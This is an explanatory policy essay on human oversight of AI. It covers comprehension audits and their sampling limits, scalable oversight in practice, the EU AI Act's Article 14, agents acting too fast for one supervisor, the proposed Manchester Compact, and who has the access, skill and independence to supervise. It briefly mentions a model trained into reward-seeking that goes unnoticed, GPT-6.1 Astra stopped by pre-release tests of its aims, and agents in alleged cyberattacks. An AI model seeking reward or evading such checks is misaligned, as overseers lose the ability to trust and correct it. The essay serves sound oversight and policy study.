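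The staff would need to understand thoroughly how the system fits together, how the important code behaves, and why the team made its main decisions. They would also need a good working knowledge of the results and any anomalies. Nobody would have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows. For each important point, at least one person in the room would need to have an adequate answer.

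Auditors would prepare in secret and give short notice, so that staff couldn't cram. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the staff could use software to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They would also have to say if they had learned something only after approving the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

The result would be a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass would set a deadline for filling a less important gap. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the staff could show that they understood it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Staff could appeal, but the pause would continue during the appeal. Managers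 could not discipline individuals for failing, since people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

The auditors would examine only a sample of projects. If a share *f* of all projects would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits would find a failure 99% of the time. If one in 20 would fail, 17 audits would find a failure only 58% of the time, and it would take 90 audits to reach 99%. Sampling can therefore reveal that a company no longer understands much of its own work, but it would probably miss one dangerous project among hundreds of well-understood ones.

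No company has tried the method, and the first trials would not bind the company that took part. The method also doesn't cover a model's own aims, which are what worry many safety researchers most. The standard doesn't require staff to explain a model's inner workings, so they could pass by explaining exactly how they had trained it, without knowing that the training had taught it to seek reward. The method is best suited to catching mistakes and sabotage in the code around a model. To check the model's aims, companies would still need tests like those that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

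### Does any company use scalable oversight?

The argument for these audits rests partly on the claim that no leading company has been documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Whether this is true depends on the definition of scalable oversight. The original definition, from Amodei and colleagues, concerns scarce human attention. Ordinary training on human feedback arguably meets that definition, and companies have used it for years.

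The claim is much more plausible for methods meant to supervise a system that outperforms its supervisor, such as debate or amplification. Two of the closest cases, Google DeepMind's debate training and Anthropic's trial of a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4, were experiments rather than regular use. In 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to give its human raters help from CriticGPT, a model that writes criticisms of code. That resembles the first step of recursive reward modelling, so the claim should probably say that nobody has documented a full protocol in regular use. Companies don't publish everything they do, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence about what they do internally.

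### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, makes human supervision a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use. The supervisor must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves strangely
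- stay aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU or whose systems produce output used there.

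None of these duties applies yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), EU governments approved a delay in June 2026. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as education and the justice system, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Many agents fall into neither group. For example, an agent that writes training code for its maker's next model would normally be outside Article 14, although its mistakes could affect every later product.

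McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the supervisor should be or how to enforce the human-in-the-loop rule. In McClune's best example, several of the hundreds of contractors OpenAI relies on to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A company that only recorded whether a person had signed off each answer would not have noticed the AI grading.

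### One person and a fast agent

Article 14 works best for a system that produces one result at a time and waits, such as software that marks a scan for a doctor to read. An agent keeps acting without waiting for review. If it acts every two seconds and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to judge each action, the supervisor can check one action in 15, or one in 150 when watching ten agents. Making the agents wait for approval would remove most of the reason for using them.

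Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach seems ill-suited to systems designed to operate largely without people. The Act treats a system's risks as fairly stable once it is in use, and the responsibilities of its makers and users as clearly separate. But an agent can change its plans and use tools that nobody considered during the original assessment. If one company's model goes wrong inside a second company's product while a third is using it, each company may lack the information needed to prevent the harm.

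One example of the problem is an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost and gave steep discounts to anyone who asked. It lost money over the month without making a single decision that a supervisor would have had to stop. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped in Anthropic's office, but at the Wall Street Journal a business with the same arrangement lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

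This is a strong objection to having one person approve each action, but a weaker one to human supervision in general. A manager who checked the weekly accounts would have noticed the cubes, and the division of work that Gaube and colleagues recommend would give someone that job. But a manager who checks only totals finds a problem after some of the damage is done. That delay is tolerable for a vending machine, but not for an agent that could delete a hospital's records in a minute.

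For actions like that, people have to set limits beforehand. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a public register that links every agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. Software would check each action against the agent's legal authority before allowing it, and the responsible person could withdraw that authority at any time. This would enforce the law as fast as the agent acts and prevent companies from disclaiming the agent's behaviour. But somebody would have to write the limits correctly, and the paper lists drafting as a weak point. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

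Courts can at least decide afterwards who was responsible. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested very capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about safety. If California wins, companies will have a legal reason to supervise their models during development as well as after release. The allegations are unproven, and a judgment could take years. OpenAI may release many more models in that time.

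### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and will use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial use.

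An international agreement would put rival companies in different countries under the same rules, but so far it has only been proposed. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. A parliamentary committee asked for such a law in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Much would depend on what governments accepted as control. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed in 2024 that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A company could technically follow that rule by having an employee approve thousands of changes that nobody had read. Human approval often adds little even when people read what they approve. The promise of independent checks is therefore the most useful part of the compact, provided the checkers can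 examine how people reach their decisions.

### Who has access, skill and independence

A good supervisor needs to see the system, understand it, and have no reason to overlook its faults, but nobody currently meets all three conditions.

| Supervisor | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety staff | Nearly everything, including unreleased models | Highest | Low, because their employer profits from releases | Immediate, if its leaders agree |
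| Regulators and courts | Whatever the law lets them demand | Often limited | High, though governments also want the economic benefits | Orders and penalties, usually after the event |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the company allows | Can be high, but few people have it | Depends on who chooses and pays them | None, unless a law or contract provides it |

OpenAI's staff could stop GPT-6.1 Astra before its release because they could test it early and knew what to look for. A regulator with the legal power to do the same might not have known the model existed. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily afford the technical expertise that supervising agents requires. The EU splits enforcement between national authorities and its own AI Office, which could slow the response when an agent causes trouble in several countries at once.

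Outside auditors could fill much of this gap if they had enough access. One voluntary standard covers their access to a company's models, data and documents, but not to its source code or staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further and promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic wants governments to require this. Neither company has promised to let evaluators test whether staff understand their own work.

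A company that grants auditors access voluntarily can also withdraw it. There are only a few leading AI companies, so an auditor that loses one as a client may lose much of its income, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Gillian Hadfield, one of the three researchers behind comprehension audits, has proposed with a colleague that governments license private regulators, which would supply the expertise, and use their legal power to require AI companies to submit to them. This would work much better if companies could not choose their own examiner, because an examiner would then gain nothing by passing a company that should have failed. Training enough auditors would still take time, since they would need to know as much about the work as the staff they question.
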